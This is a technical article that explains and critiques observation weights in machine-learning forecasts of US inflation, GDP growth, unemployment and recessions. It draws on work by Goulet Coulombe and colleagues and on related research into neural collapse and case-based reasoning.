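Goulet Coulombe and colleagues have published their R code, DualML, on GitHub. According to the macroforecast documentation, DualML covers least squares, ridge regression, kernel ridge regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. It is a good starting point for reproducing the published results for the inflation network.

The free Python package macroforecast (2026) runs and compares macroeconomic forecasts. Its optional deep-learning installation adds LSTM and transformer models. Its module for observation weights takes its formulas from a Python version of the DualML code. In July 2026, the package's documentation still listed the neural network method as deferred, along with boosted trees and classification. A later release may have added it.

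An analyst can already use the package's ridge function for a neural network by supplying H and h in place of the raw inputs. The function needs no fitted model, only a table of training features and a table of features for the new cases. The analyst still has to search for λ, loop over the networks and average the results.

The default λ of 10⁻⁸ is too small for most networks with more features than training quarters, so the analyst should set λ explicitly. Setting the "ridge_penalty_scale" option to "none" stops the ridge function from multiplying λ by the number of observations. The "normalize" option is off by default. Turning it on rescales the weights to sum to one, so the contributions generally no longer add up to the forecast.

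The package does not calculate observation weights automatically after a forecasting run, because its table of completed forecasts lacks the fitted model and the exact training data. The user has to supply both. According to the documentation, this avoids explaining a forecast with the wrong data or with data from after the forecast date. The module can also add up weights and contributions over named episodes, such as the financial crisis, which saves some work when a recession spans several quarters.

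## What have the weights shown in economic forecasts?

A forecast from the inflation network comes with 235 observation weights. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues condense such lists into a few summary measures and charts, then use them to explain forecasts of US inflation, GDP growth, unemployment and recessions. Most of their examples come from the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the years after the pandemic. (Below, 2020Q3 means the third quarter of 2020.)

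### The summary measures

Concentration is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that belongs to the largest Q% of the weights:

concentration = (sum of the largest Q% of |wᵢ|) / Σ|wᵢ|

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues set Q to 5 and round down, so with 235 quarters the measure covers the 11 largest weights. If all weights were equal, the measure would be about 5%. The researchers trust a forecast that draws on many past quarters more than one that depends on a few, but they consider a forecast with nearly equal weights little better than a guess.

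Leverage and short position are sums:

leverage = Σwᵢ

short position = Σwᵢ over the observations with wᵢ < 0

A negative weight reverses the effect of a past outcome on the forecast, just as a short position gains when an asset's price falls. This assumes that opposite conditions have opposite effects, which may be wrong. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, never have negative weights, and their leverage is always one.

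The other two measures compare several forecasts. With w_ji as the weight of training observation i in forecast j, they are:

turnover = Σⱼ Σᵢ |w_ji − w_(j−1)i|

overall historical importance of observation i = Σⱼ |w_ji|

In the three-observation example, the weights were 0.75, −0.25 and 0.5. Five percent of three observations rounds down to zero, so concentration is calculated from the single largest weight, giving 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. Leverage is 1.0 and the short position is −0.25. If the next new case is (0, 1), the weights become −0.125, 0.375 and 0.25. Turnover between the two forecasts is 0.875 + 0.625 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the overall historical importance of the three observations is 0.875, 0.625 and 0.75.

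Turnover is a total, so it grows with the number of forecasts. The inflation test has 17 forecasts and therefore 16 changes, so the network's turnover of 15.71 averages about 1 per quarter. A random forest that moved all its weight to different quarters from one forecast to the next would have a turnover of 2 for that change.

Leverage needs the most care. Because the network's outcomes are standardised, its forecast is

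ŷ = μ + L(m − μ)

where μ is the historical average, L is the leverage and m is the weighted average of past outcomes, Σwᵢyᵢ/L. Suppose average inflation is 3.6% and the weighted average is 2%. The forecast is 2% if leverage is 1, but −1.5% if leverage is 3.18, the network's value for 2020Q3. High leverage exaggerates whatever the past episodes suggest.

The short position leaves out the implied weight on the historical average, which is −2.18 in the quarter when the network's leverage is 3.18. Spreading this weight over the 235 quarters would lower each weight by 0.0093 and turn many small positive weights negative. The network's published short position for that quarter, −0.13, is therefore not comparable with the −5.27 of ridge regression, whose leverage is 1.00.

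### Reading the charts

The simplest chart shows the weights by date. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues smooth them with a four-quarter moving average, so an isolated weight of 0.2 appears as 0.05 over four quarters. For inflation and for GDP growth in the financial crisis, they also divide the weights by their average absolute value. This makes the models' patterns easier to compare but removes differences in leverage, so the charts don't show that the network's weights for 2020Q3 were more than three times as large in total as those for 2022Q2.

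The second kind of chart plots the running total of contributions, starting at the historical average μ and adding wᵢ(yᵢ − μ) for each observation. In the three-observation example, the line starts at 3.67 and moves to 2.42, 2.33 and finally 3. Observation 2 now lowers the forecast by only 0.08 instead of 1, because its outcome of 4 is close to the average.

A line can therefore be flat even when the weights are large. For GDP growth in 2009Q4, all the models had high weights on the first quarters of past recoveries, yet the lines stayed nearly flat. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues explain that growth in those periods was close to average, though this is truer of some recoveries than others. According to *Real Gross Domestic Product*, from the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, annualised growth was 3.2% in 1991Q2 and 3.4% in 2002Q1, but 7.0% in 1975Q3 and 9.4% in 1983Q2.

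### The forecasting exercise

The quarterly data start in 1961Q2. For the financial crisis, training ends in 2007Q1 and the forecasts run from 2007Q2 to 2009Q4. For the pandemic and its aftermath, training ends in 2019Q4. Outcomes after the training period can't have weight, which limits the historical comparisons. A forecast for 2022Q2, for example, uses recent data as inputs, but the inflation outcomes of 2021 have no weight in it.

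In every application, the network has the same settings as in the inflation example. Its rivals are:

- ridge regression and kernel ridge regression
- a random forest of 500 trees
- boosted trees, from the LightGBM software
- a factor-augmented autoregression, which uses past values of the outcome and four statistical factors
- for inflation only, the Hemisphere Neural Network, whose structure follows the Phillips curve

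The benchmark, AR(4), regresses the outcome on its own last four values. Relative error is a model's root mean squared error divided by that of AR(4), so a value below 1 means the model has a smaller error than AR(4).

### Inflation after the pandemic

Over the whole inflation test, the ordinary network was much less accurate than AR(4):

| Model | Leverage, 2020Q3 | Short position, 2020Q3 | Turnover | Relative error, 2020Q1–2024Q1 | Relative error, 2021Q1–2024Q1 |
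|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.18 | −0.13 | 15.71 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Hemisphere network | 0.43 | −2.41 | 26.97 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Boosted trees | 1.00 | 0 | 12.76 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0 | 10.15 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.99 | −2.42 | 89.55 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Ridge regression | 1.00 | −5.27 | 97.79 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| Factor-augmented autoregression | 1.00 | −18.78 | 264.86 | 4.30 | 1.82 |

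The forecast for 2020Q3, which was far too low, shows why leverage, the sum of the absolute weights, matters. Leverage was 3.18, and the weights on 2009Q1 and 2001Q4 stand out but together made up only about a tenth of it. The 11 largest weights, the top 5%, made up 35%. The rest was spread over many other quarters, including earlier crises in the 1980s and 1990s.

Other models made different errors. The Hemisphere network and ridge regression had positive weights on the financial crisis and negative weights on the second inflation surge of the 1970s. In effect, they treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s. Both episodes lowered their forecasts. Boosted trees had nearly half of their weight on the top 5% of quarters, but inflation was very low in only a few of those, so their forecast fell less.

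By 2021Q1, inflation had reached 4%. The network's forecast was close to the historical average of 3.6%, with a concentration of 0.19 and a leverage of 1.36. The forecast was good even though, according to Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, the network was one of several models with fairly even weights and no clear historical comparison.

The Hemisphere network's forecast was higher. Its largest weight was on 1979Q2, at the start of the second oil crisis, though it also put considerable weight on the years after the financial crisis. For 2021Q2, it put most of its weight on both inflation surges of the 1970s, and its forecast of 5% was accurate. Kernel ridge regression already had high weights on both surges in 2021Q1, which pointed in the right direction, but its forecast for that quarter was too high.

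The ordinary network's forecast for 2021Q2 was 7.5 percentage points too low. Its weights were on periods when inflation was mostly low or falling (the mid-1980s, 2009Q1, 2015Q1 and the expansion between the financial crisis and the pandemic), with almost no weight on the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. Its forecasts for the quarters just before and after were reasonable, which makes the sudden change suspicious.

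For 2022Q2, when inflation peaked, the network had high weights on both inflation surges of the 1970s. The largest were on 1973Q3, at the start of the first oil crisis, and 1978Q4, during the Iranian Revolution. The second surge raised the forecast more than the first. The Hemisphere network's weights peaked slightly later, in 1974Q2 and 1980Q1. Of the models that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues discuss for this quarter, only ridge regression did not have high weights on the 1970s surges, and it missed most of the surge that peaked in 2022Q2.

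These comparisons are plausible, but the charts can be described in more than one way. For 2021Q1, the 2024 paper groups boosted trees with the models that had fairly even weights and forecasts near 3.6%. In their 2025 policy brief, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that boosted trees had greater weight on the last 30 years and a forecast only modestly above 2%. The first description suggests "no clear parallel", while the second suggests "a return to normal", so a reader would draw different conclusions from them.

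### The financial crisis

The network did much better in 2008 and 2009. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues revised its summary measures slightly in their March 2026 slides, and the table uses the revised values. The growth figures are FRED's current estimates, at annual rates.

| Quarter | GDP growth | Concentration | Leverage | Short position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008Q1 | −1.7% | 0.37 | 0.80 | −0.03 |
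| 2008Q4 | −8.5% | 0.33 | 1.31 | −0.04 |
| 2009Q4 | 4.4% | 0.28 | 1.71 | −0.04 |

In the 2024 draft, leverage was 0.86, 1.34 and 1.73. Random starting coefficients could explain such small changes in the network, but the measures also changed for the factor-augmented autoregression, which has no random start, so the data or the procedure must have changed too. The relative errors are still identical in both versions.

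Both the network's forecast for 2008Q1 and actual growth were slightly negative. For 2008Q4, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, only the network and the factor-augmented autoregression forecast clearly negative growth. The network's forecast put weight on every major recession in its training data, especially 1974. The random forest's weights followed a similar pattern but were smaller on recessions, with little or none on 2001, and its forecast was milder. Leverage above one strengthened the network's forecast in 2008Q4, when past recessions were good parallels, but made an already bad forecast worse in 2020Q3.

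The factor-augmented autoregression and the network both had a relative error of 0.63 over the 11 quarters, but their weights gave very different historical explanations for the forecasts. The autoregression's short position for 2008Q4 was −1.68, because it lowered the forecast by treating current conditions as the opposite of past expansions. Its turnover was 99.81, compared with 6.81 for the network.

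For unemployment, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues focus on 2009Q1, when the unemployment rate rose fastest. The network made the most accurate one-quarter-ahead forecast of the six models. The largest contributions to that forecast came from 1975Q1, 1982Q2 and 2001Q4, and its leverage was 2.06. At two and four quarters ahead, the forecasts were lower and leverage fell to 1.06 and 0.87, though the main historical parallels were similar.

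The errors over all 11 quarters are less favourable to the network than this single date:

| Model | GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead | Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | Unemployment, 2 quarters ahead | Unemployment, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Factor-augmented autoregression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
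| Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.11 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 0.88 |

The factor-augmented autoregression was better than the network one and four quarters ahead. Even kernel ridge regression, which forecast only a modest rise for 2009Q1, had a lower error than the network four quarters ahead. Judging the models by 2009Q1 alone would give the wrong ranking.

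### The recession that did not come

After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, most of the models, using data up to 2022Q3, forecast zero or negative growth over the next two quarters. The network again gave high weights to the financial crisis, and also to past periods of rapid rate increases. The random forest did the same, as did kernel ridge regression to a lesser extent. Professional forecasters expected growth of 1.2% in 2022Q4 and 1.1% in 2023Q1, while current FRED data show 2.8% and 2.9%. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues acknowledge that the models overreacted.

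The forecasts for 2025 are more interesting because they were published before the outcome was known. With data up to 2024Q1, the network forecast a mild contraction in 2025Q1. Its weights were mainly on the financial crisis and the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s. Ridge regression predicted growth close to the historical average.

GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6% in 2025Q1, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), and FRED still had the same figure in June 2026. Unlike ridge regression, the network predicted the correct sign a year ahead.

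It's less clear that the historical parallels were right. Growth rebounded to 3.8% in the next quarter, mainly because of lower imports (which are subtracted in calculating GDP) and higher consumer spending, according to the bureau. The large effect of imports suggests that the timing of trade explains much of the fall in 2025Q1. Tight money and financial stress, the usual links to 1981 and 2008, would probably have weakened the economy for longer, but growth stayed positive in every quarter through 2026Q3, when it was 4.3% according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

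The network also gave a false alarm. In their slides, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point to first signs of a slowdown two quarters ahead, in 2024Q3, but growth in that quarter was 3.3%. The March 2026 slides still present these forecasts under the question of whether a recession is coming and don't compare them with the outcomes.

The Richmond Fed explains that a recession involves broad declines in output, employment, income and sales, and that a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides the official dates. A fall in GDP is therefore not necessarily a recession. As of August 2026, the last entry in the committee's list of business cycles on the NBER website was from 2020, so there has been no official recession in the period that the models were forecasting.

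Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained separate classification models on monthly data to forecast recession probabilities. Twelve months ahead, the neural network gave probabilities of 0% for May 2023, 10% for May 2024 and 33% for May 2025. The random forest gave over 50% for May 2024 and almost 75% for May 2025, with the largest contributions from the early 1980s and the financial crisis. Kernel ridge regression gave over 90% for May 2024, mostly because of the recession after the first oil crisis.

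The network's lower probabilities look better in hindsight, but three dates are too few to judge them, and a 33% chance of a recession is compatible with no recession. The network's contributions were also moderate and spread over the sample, so there were fewer links to particular historical episodes to check than in the random forest, whose running total rose in steps at each major recession.

### Could an analyst have corrected the bad forecasts?

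Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that the weights could have helped analysts at the time. In 2020, an analyst could have removed the implausible contributions from the Hemisphere network's and ridge regression's forecasts for 2020Q3, and neither would then have predicted deflation. They also write that by mid-2021 the Hemisphere network's weights gave analysts quantitative reasons to expect high inflation to return. They suggest that a similar correction might have been possible for the ordinary network's 2021Q2 forecast, but they don't test it.

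The argument is somewhat convincing, because an analyst in 2020 could have doubted the comparison with a banking crisis without knowing the eventual inflation rate. Without the weights, the analyst would have had only a strange forecast and no obvious way to begin investigating it.

However, the boosted trees' forecast for 2020Q2 shows how hard it is to turn this into a rule. It correctly predicted a fall in inflation and relied mainly on 2008Q4, 2009Q1 and 2015Q1. An analyst who rejected parallels with the financial crisis because the pandemic was different would have spoiled this forecast, though the same correction would have helped one quarter later. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they presented the first parallel as a success and the second as a mistake.

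A convincing parallel can also lead to a wrong forecast. In 2022, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation, as it had in the early 1980s, so few analysts would have removed the comparison with that period. It led to a forecast of a contraction that didn't happen. In 2021, many economists expected inflation to be temporary, so they could have looked at the same weights and rejected the Hemisphere network's parallel with the 1970s instead of the ordinary network's parallel with the 2010s.

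The summary measures don't offer a simple warning either:

| Network forecast | Concentration | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2020Q3 | 0.35 | 3.18 | Far too low |
| Unemployment, 2009Q1, one quarter ahead | 0.38 | 2.06 | Most accurate of six models |
| GDP growth, 2009Q4 | 0.28 | 1.71 | Accurate |
| Inflation, 2021Q1 | 0.19 | 1.36 | About 0.4 points too low |
| GDP growth, 2008Q4 | 0.33 | 1.31 | Clearly negative, unlike most rivals |
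| GDP growth, 2008Q1 | 0.37 | 0.80 | Accurate |
| Inflation, 2021Q2 | Not published | Not published | 7.5 points too low |

The forecast with the highest leverage is very bad, but the one with the second highest is among the best, and concentration is about the same in both. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues don't report these measures for 2021Q2, when a warning would have been most useful. A leverage above 3 probably deserves attention whatever the forecast, because it means the model is extrapolating a long way, but one example isn't enough to set a threshold.

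A fair test would fix the rule in advance. For example, a forecaster could reduce leverage to 1 whenever it exceeds 2, apply this rule to every forecast over twenty years, and compare the errors with and without the correction. Human judgement would be harder to test, because analysts would have to record, before they knew the outcome, which contributions they would remove, in ordinary quarters as well as crises. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues have published neither kind of test.

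### The discussant's criticisms

Potjagailo made a related objection in March 2026, that the paper shows forecasts for specific episodes, such as 2008 and 2022, without a systematic evaluation over time. She found it unclear which model performs best and asked for more explanation of how weighting certain periods affects accuracy. She also found the exercise, with its four applications and many models, fragmented and difficult to follow.

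The paper reports forecast errors for whole test periods, but these periods are short and contain extreme events, so a few very large errors can determine the ranking. The test period for the financial crisis has 11 quarters, and the one for inflation has 17. For example, leaving out 2020 lowers the factor-augmented autoregression's relative error for inflation from 4.30 to 1.82.

The published figures also support her criticism that some weight series are erratic, though less for networks than for linear models. In the inflation test, turnover per quarter is almost 17 for the factor-augmented autoregression, about 6 for ridge regression, 1.7 for the Hemisphere network and 1 for the ordinary network. However, low turnover doesn't prove that the weights are sensible. The ordinary network's weights changed abruptly in 2021Q2, and a total over the whole test period can hide one bad quarter.

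Potjagailo suggested concentrating on a single application, preferably inflation, where data revisions are less of a problem than for GDP. The paper would first run the models over an expanding or rolling window, for example from 2000, and compare their accuracy. It would then show how the importance of past episodes changes over time before examining individual forecasts. She considered overall historical importance more revealing than the weight charts and regretted that it appears only in the appendix, where Goulet Coulombe and colleagues sum it over five-year intervals.

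That measure would need an adjustment for networks because it adds up absolute weights, so forecasts with high leverage count more. The network's absolute weights sum to 3.44 for 2020Q3 but only 0.97 for 2022Q2, so the 2020Q3 forecast counts three and a half times as much, even though it was a failure. Dividing each forecast's weights by their absolute sum first would give every quarter equal influence.

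Goulet Coulombe and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. Their slides for the same conference list ideas for future work, but a longer evaluation isn't among them.

### A longer test and the weights in LGB+

Two months later, Goulet Coulombe published a broader evaluation in the paper on LGB+, which combines decision trees with linear terms. The evaluation covers six variables at three horizons, and the models are retrained every two years as new data arrive. It also shifts 37 slowly released series by one quarter so that the models use only what a forecaster could have known. The 2024 paper describes no such adjustment.

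The ordinary network's results are mixed. It beat the autoregressive benchmark in 8 of 15 combinations of variable and horizon from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4, but in only 5 after the pandemic. Its relative error for GDP growth one quarter ahead was 0.89 over the longer period, compared with 0.63 during the financial crisis alone. The Hemisphere network did better on inflation, beating the benchmark at all three horizons before the pandemic and at two of the three afterwards.

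This answers part of Potjagailo's criticism by showing how the networks perform outside a few selected quarters, but it doesn't evaluate their weights. The paper reports observation weights only for the version of LGB+ that alternates between trees and linear terms on a fixed schedule. Goulet Coulombe has not yet implemented the weights for the other version, which compares a tree with a linear term at each step and adds the better one.

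Three forecasts illustrate what the split of each weight into a linear part and a tree part adds:

- For unemployment in 2009Q2, the forecast was 0.98 and the outcome 1.03. The year from 2008Q2 to 2009Q1 had a total weight of 0.35, mostly from the linear part, which reflects the tendency of rising unemployment to keep rising. The year from 1974Q4 had a weight of 0.24, from both parts.
- For the change in the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates in 2024Q4, the forecast was 0.72 and the outcome 0.93. The four quarters of 1981 had the largest total weight, 0.15, mostly from trees.
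- For housing starts in 2022Q3, the year from 2021Q3 to 2022Q2 had the largest weight, 0.09, followed by 1981 with 0.07. The housing crisis of 2007–08 had almost none, and there were negative weights around 1983, when falling interest rates led to a strong recovery in housing.

The split is only indicative, as Goulet Coulombe notes, because trees can also pick up linear relationships. He chose these dates because they are economically interesting, so they have the same selection problem as the earlier examples.

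In two of the three forecasts, the most important period was the year just before. That could not have happened in the earlier exercise, where training stopped in 2007Q1 or 2019Q4. The network's forecast for unemployment in 2009Q1 drew on 1975, 1982 and 2001 because it had no outcomes from 2008. If a central bank retrains its network regularly, much of the weight may be on the last few quarters. The explanation would then draw less on distant historical episodes and be more like an ordinary autoregression.

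## Does a large weight mean that a past case resembles the present one?

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the observation weights proximity scores and interpret a large weight as a sign that a past quarter resembles the present. The earlier example with three observations makes this look doubtful, because observation 2 had no features in common with the new case but its weight was −0.25 instead of zero. The interpretation can still be defended, because the inverse matrix changes the scale on which the formula compares cases, and on that new scale every weight is a plain inner product.

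### Rescaling the features

Goulet Coulombe derives the scale in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*. Take least squares (λ = 0) and suppose HᵀH has an inverse. It can be written as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the sum of squares of the training cases along each direction. Splitting the inverse into two equal halves gives

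w = h(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ = (hUΛ^(−1/2))(HUΛ^(−1/2))ᵀ = fFᵀ

Here f is the new case in rescaled features, and F holds the rescaled training cases fᵢ. Each weight is therefore just the inner product wᵢ = ⟨f, fᵢ⟩. Multiplying out gives FᵀF = I, so the rescaled features are orthogonal and have the same sum of squares. If the original features have mean zero, the rescaled ones are uncorrelated.

In the three-observation example, Λ contains 3 for the direction in which both features rise together and 1 for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. The new case (2, 0) becomes (0.82, 1.41), and the training cases become:

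| Observation | Original features | Rescaled features | Angle with new case, original | Angle with new case, rescaled | Weight (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.41, 0.71) | 0° | 0° | 1.33 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.41, −0.71) | 90° | 120° | −0.67 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.82, 0) | 45° | 60° | 0.67 |

The rescaling explains the odd weight on observation 2. The training cases vary more along the direction in which the two features rise together, so the formula shrinks that direction and gives more importance to the difference between the features. The new case has only the first feature and observation 2 has only the second, so after rescaling they are partly opposite rather than unrelated.

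A ridge penalty replaces Λ with Λ + λI. The directions stay the same, but those in which the training cases hardly vary are scaled up less.

Goulet Coulombe also proves that this scale is optimal among similarity measures of the form hΩhᵢᵀ, where Ω is any fixed matrix. Only Ω = (HᵀH)⁻¹ minimises the squared training error for every possible list of outcomes. For one particular list, other matrices do equally well, including some that compare cases along only one direction. This exception matters for networks because they usually learn their features from one list of outcomes.

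So for least squares the answer is yes, if "resembles" means having a large inner product in the rescaled features. However, Goulet Coulombe describes the result as "entirely mechanical". It holds for any dataset, even one of random numbers, so it can't show that the similarity makes economic sense.

### Length without resemblance

With many training observations, as with one, each weight combines two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

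wᵢ = ‖f‖ × ‖fᵢ‖ × cos γᵢ

In the example, the new case has a rescaled length of 1.63 and each training case has a length of 0.82. If the new case were (10, 0) instead of (2, 0), its angles with the three training cases would stay the same and it would resemble them no more closely, but the weights would be five times as large, at 6.67, −3.33 and 3.33.

The new case's length multiplies every weight equally, so the ranking of past quarters depends only on their own lengths and their cosines with the new case. The squared length of a training case equals the weight on its own outcome in its own fitted value, and is larger for quarters with unusual features. Suppose a crisis quarter has a length of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.5 with the present, while a quiet quarter has a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.8. The crisis quarter gets the larger weight (0.45 against 0.40, before multiplying by the new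 case's length), although the quiet quarter is the better match. Crises therefore tend to rank too high in a chart of raw weights. Dividing each weight by both lengths leaves the cosine, which is the fairer measure of resemblance.

Another problem arises when the network has more features than training cases. If λ is close to zero and the rows of H are linearly independent, the rescaled training cases all have length one and are at right angles to one another. Two neighbouring quarters of the same recession are then no more alike than a quarter from 1974 and one from 1996. A larger λ restores some of the similarity between past quarters, which is another reason to check how the weights change with λ.

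### Similar circumstances or similar forecasts?

A network's hidden features depend on the outcome it learns to predict, so the same two quarters can be close in a network that predicts inflation and far apart in one that predicts unemployment.

This helps forecasting, because a network should ignore differences that don't affect the outcome, but it can make the explanation circular. If the hidden features contain only the forecast, then "inflation will be low because the present resembles 2009" means only that the network predicts low inflation for both periods.

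Research on neural collapse shows that this can happen. In classifiers, neural collapse means that late in training the hidden features of all cases in a class converge to nearly the same point. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a counterpart in networks that predict quantities. With n outcomes per case, it has three conditions:

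- The hidden features of the training cases lie almost entirely in an n-dimensional space, although the layer may have hundreds of units.
- The final-layer coefficients span the same space.
- The lengths of the coefficient vectors and the angles between them follow from the variances and correlations of the outcomes.

They found all three conditions in six datasets on robot control, simulated driving and estimating age from photographs. For a single outcome, the third condition imposes no constraint, and the other two mean that the features collapse to a line.

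To explain the pattern, Andriopoulos and colleagues treat the hidden features as numbers that training can choose freely, with a penalty on the features as well as on the final-layer coefficients. For a single outcome and moderate penalties, the best features are

hᵢ = c(yᵢ − ȳ)e

where ȳ is the average outcome, c is a constant and e is any direction of length one. Each training case is then represented only by how far its outcome was from average.

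Suppose three past outcomes, measured from their average, are −2, −1 and 3, and the forecast for a new case is 2.8. The squared outcomes add up to 14, so with a negligible ridge penalty the weights are

wᵢ = 2.8 × yᵢ/14, or −0.4, −0.2 and 0.6

The contributions are 0.8, 0.2 and 1.8, which correctly add up to 2.8. But the third case has a weight of 0.6 whether its high inflation came from an oil shock, a wage spiral or a new sales tax. A past case with exactly the same circumstances as the present one but an average outcome would have a weight of zero.

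In the limit, each case's share of the forecast is its squared outcome divided by 14, so the shares are 29%, 7% and 64% for every forecast the network makes. For example, a forecast of −1.4 has weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and the same three percentages. The historical explanation would then give no information beyond the forecast itself.

Looking at an earlier layer may not help. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern below the last layer in several networks. They define a collapsed layer as one that contains only information about the outcome. When they trained a network on four closely related measurements of computer running time, the features collapsed to roughly one dimension instead of four. Training on several outcomes therefore preserves more information about a case's circumstances only if the outcomes differ enough.

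Both papers found that collapse depends on weight decay. Andriopoulos and colleagues saw no collapse without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. In Rangamani and Unal's driving example, networks with too little weight decay to collapse still had low training and test errors. This suggests that a network can predict well without discarding the circumstances, which is encouraging for anyone who wants meaningful weights.

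### Have the economic networks collapsed?

The training settings suggest that they haven't. The inflation network has no listed weight decay, stops early and makes at most 100 passes through the data. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained their robot-control networks for 200,000 to 1.5 million passes, while Rangamani and Unal used 1,000 for most of their feed-forward networks. The inflation network uses dropout, which also penalises the final layer, but neither paper tested whether dropout has the same effect as weight decay.

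The published summary measures are also inconsistent with the limit in the example. In that limit, the weights should sum to zero, because the outcomes' deviations from their average do, and the negative weights should be as large in total as the positive ones. For the third quarter of 2020, the inflation network's weights summed to 3.18, and negative weights made up 4% of the absolute total. Negative weights have a similarly small share in the GDP forecasts that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues examine.

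However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. The inflation network uses max{0, x}, so its hidden features can't be negative and can't take the form in the example unless the analyst centres them. But suppose one feature measures how far an outcome was above average and another how far it was below. The three past cases become (0, 2), (0, 1) and (3, 0). A forecast of 2.8 then has weights of 0, 0 and 0.93, and a forecast of −2 has weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. None of these weights is negative, yet similarity still depends only on the outcome, so every forecast of a recession would give weight to past recessions, whatever caused them.

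The network's GDP forecast for the fourth quarter of 2009 is better evidence that its features contain more than the outcome. The forecast had high weights on the first quarters of past recoveries, including some in which growth was close to average. Features that contained only the outcome would have given those near-average quarters almost no weight.

Two simple checks would answer this question for a particular network. The first is Rangamani and Unal's measure of collapse, which for a single outcome is the share of the variance in the hidden features that lies outside their main direction. If that share is close to zero, the features have collapsed. The second is to plot the weights against the past outcomes. If the outcomes alone almost determine the weights, the chart of historical parallels contains little information about circumstances. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report neither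 check.

### Negative weights

Negative weights are harder to interpret as resemblance. In the rescaled space, a negative weight means the angle between two cases is more than 90 degrees. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that using opposites can make a forecast more efficient, because one past episode provides information about two kinds of situation. But they also give an example of how this can go wrong. Inflation fell sharply in 2008 after a slump and a drop in oil prices, so in a sudden boom a model could reverse that episode and forecast implausibly high inflation.

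Some methods rule out negative weights. A nearest-neighbour forecast averages the outcomes of the most similar cases and ignores the rest. The attention modules in language models usually pass similarities through the softmax function, which makes every weight positive. As Goulet Coulombe puts it, "there is no such thing as *negative* attention", whereas least squares routinely assigns negative weights.

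Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, examine when weights that can be positive or negative count as a form of reasoning from past cases. They judge this against case-based decision theory, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995. In this theory, a person values an action by adding up its payoffs in past cases, each multiplied by that case's relevance to the present one. Relevance can be zero but not negative.

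Yan and colleagues take a trained network that scores several possible actions, freeze its last hidden layer and fit a regression of each action's past payoffs on the hidden features. This gives the same observation weights as the primal formula, and one set of weights serves all the actions. The preference for action a over action b is then

Σ wᵢ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b))

where rᵢ(a) is the payoff of action a in past case i. If none of the weights is negative, they can serve as relevance in the theory. If some are, the sum is still correct, but it is no longer an example of case-based reasoning in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense.

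### What the experiments found

The regression's scores differ slightly from the network's, so the two could give different actions the highest score. Yan and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the regression's top action leads by more than twice the largest difference between the two sets of scores. The factor is two because, at worst, the error lowers the top action's score and raises another action's score by the same amount.

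One example concerns low, medium and high bids in an electricity market. The network's scores were 13.91, 7.35 and −2.36, and the regression's were 14.06, 6.07 and −2.60. The low bid leads by 7.99 in the regression, and the largest difference in scores is 1.29. Since 7.99 is more than 2.57, the theorem guarantees that both models choose the low bid. The results for whole test sets were:

| Task | Same decision, all cases | Cases with a guarantee | Same decision, cases without a guarantee |
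|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Loan approval (census income data) | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Credit limits (card default data) | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The inputs come from real data, but Yan and colleagues constructed the payoffs. The table therefore shows that the regression is a good substitute for these networks, but it doesn't show that the decisions would be good in practice.

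None of the 250 bidding cases that Yan and colleagues examined met the condition on the signs. Every case had negative weights, which made up 44% of the weights on average. Setting them to zero is risky because the upper bound on the resulting change in the scores was typically more than 50 times the winning action's lead. The actual change may be much smaller, but the bound does not guarantee that the same action would still win.

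Another comparison shows that agreement on decisions reveals little about the reasons for them. Yan and colleagues built a simple rule that averages the payoffs of the 50 most similar past cases, using non-negative weights based on the raw inputs. The rule chose the same bid as the network in 95.9% of cases, but its scores for the high bid had a correlation of only 0.11 with the network's.

Their controlled experiment comes closest to testing whether large weights identify similar circumstances. They generated payoffs from a known similarity rule, trained a small network on 500 cases, and compared its contributions with reference contributions based on the true similarity between situations. The regression reproduced the network's scores almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9998, but its contributions had a correlation of only 0.60 with the reference ones. About 17 of the 30 cases with the largest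 contributions were the same in both lists, compared with about two expected by chance.

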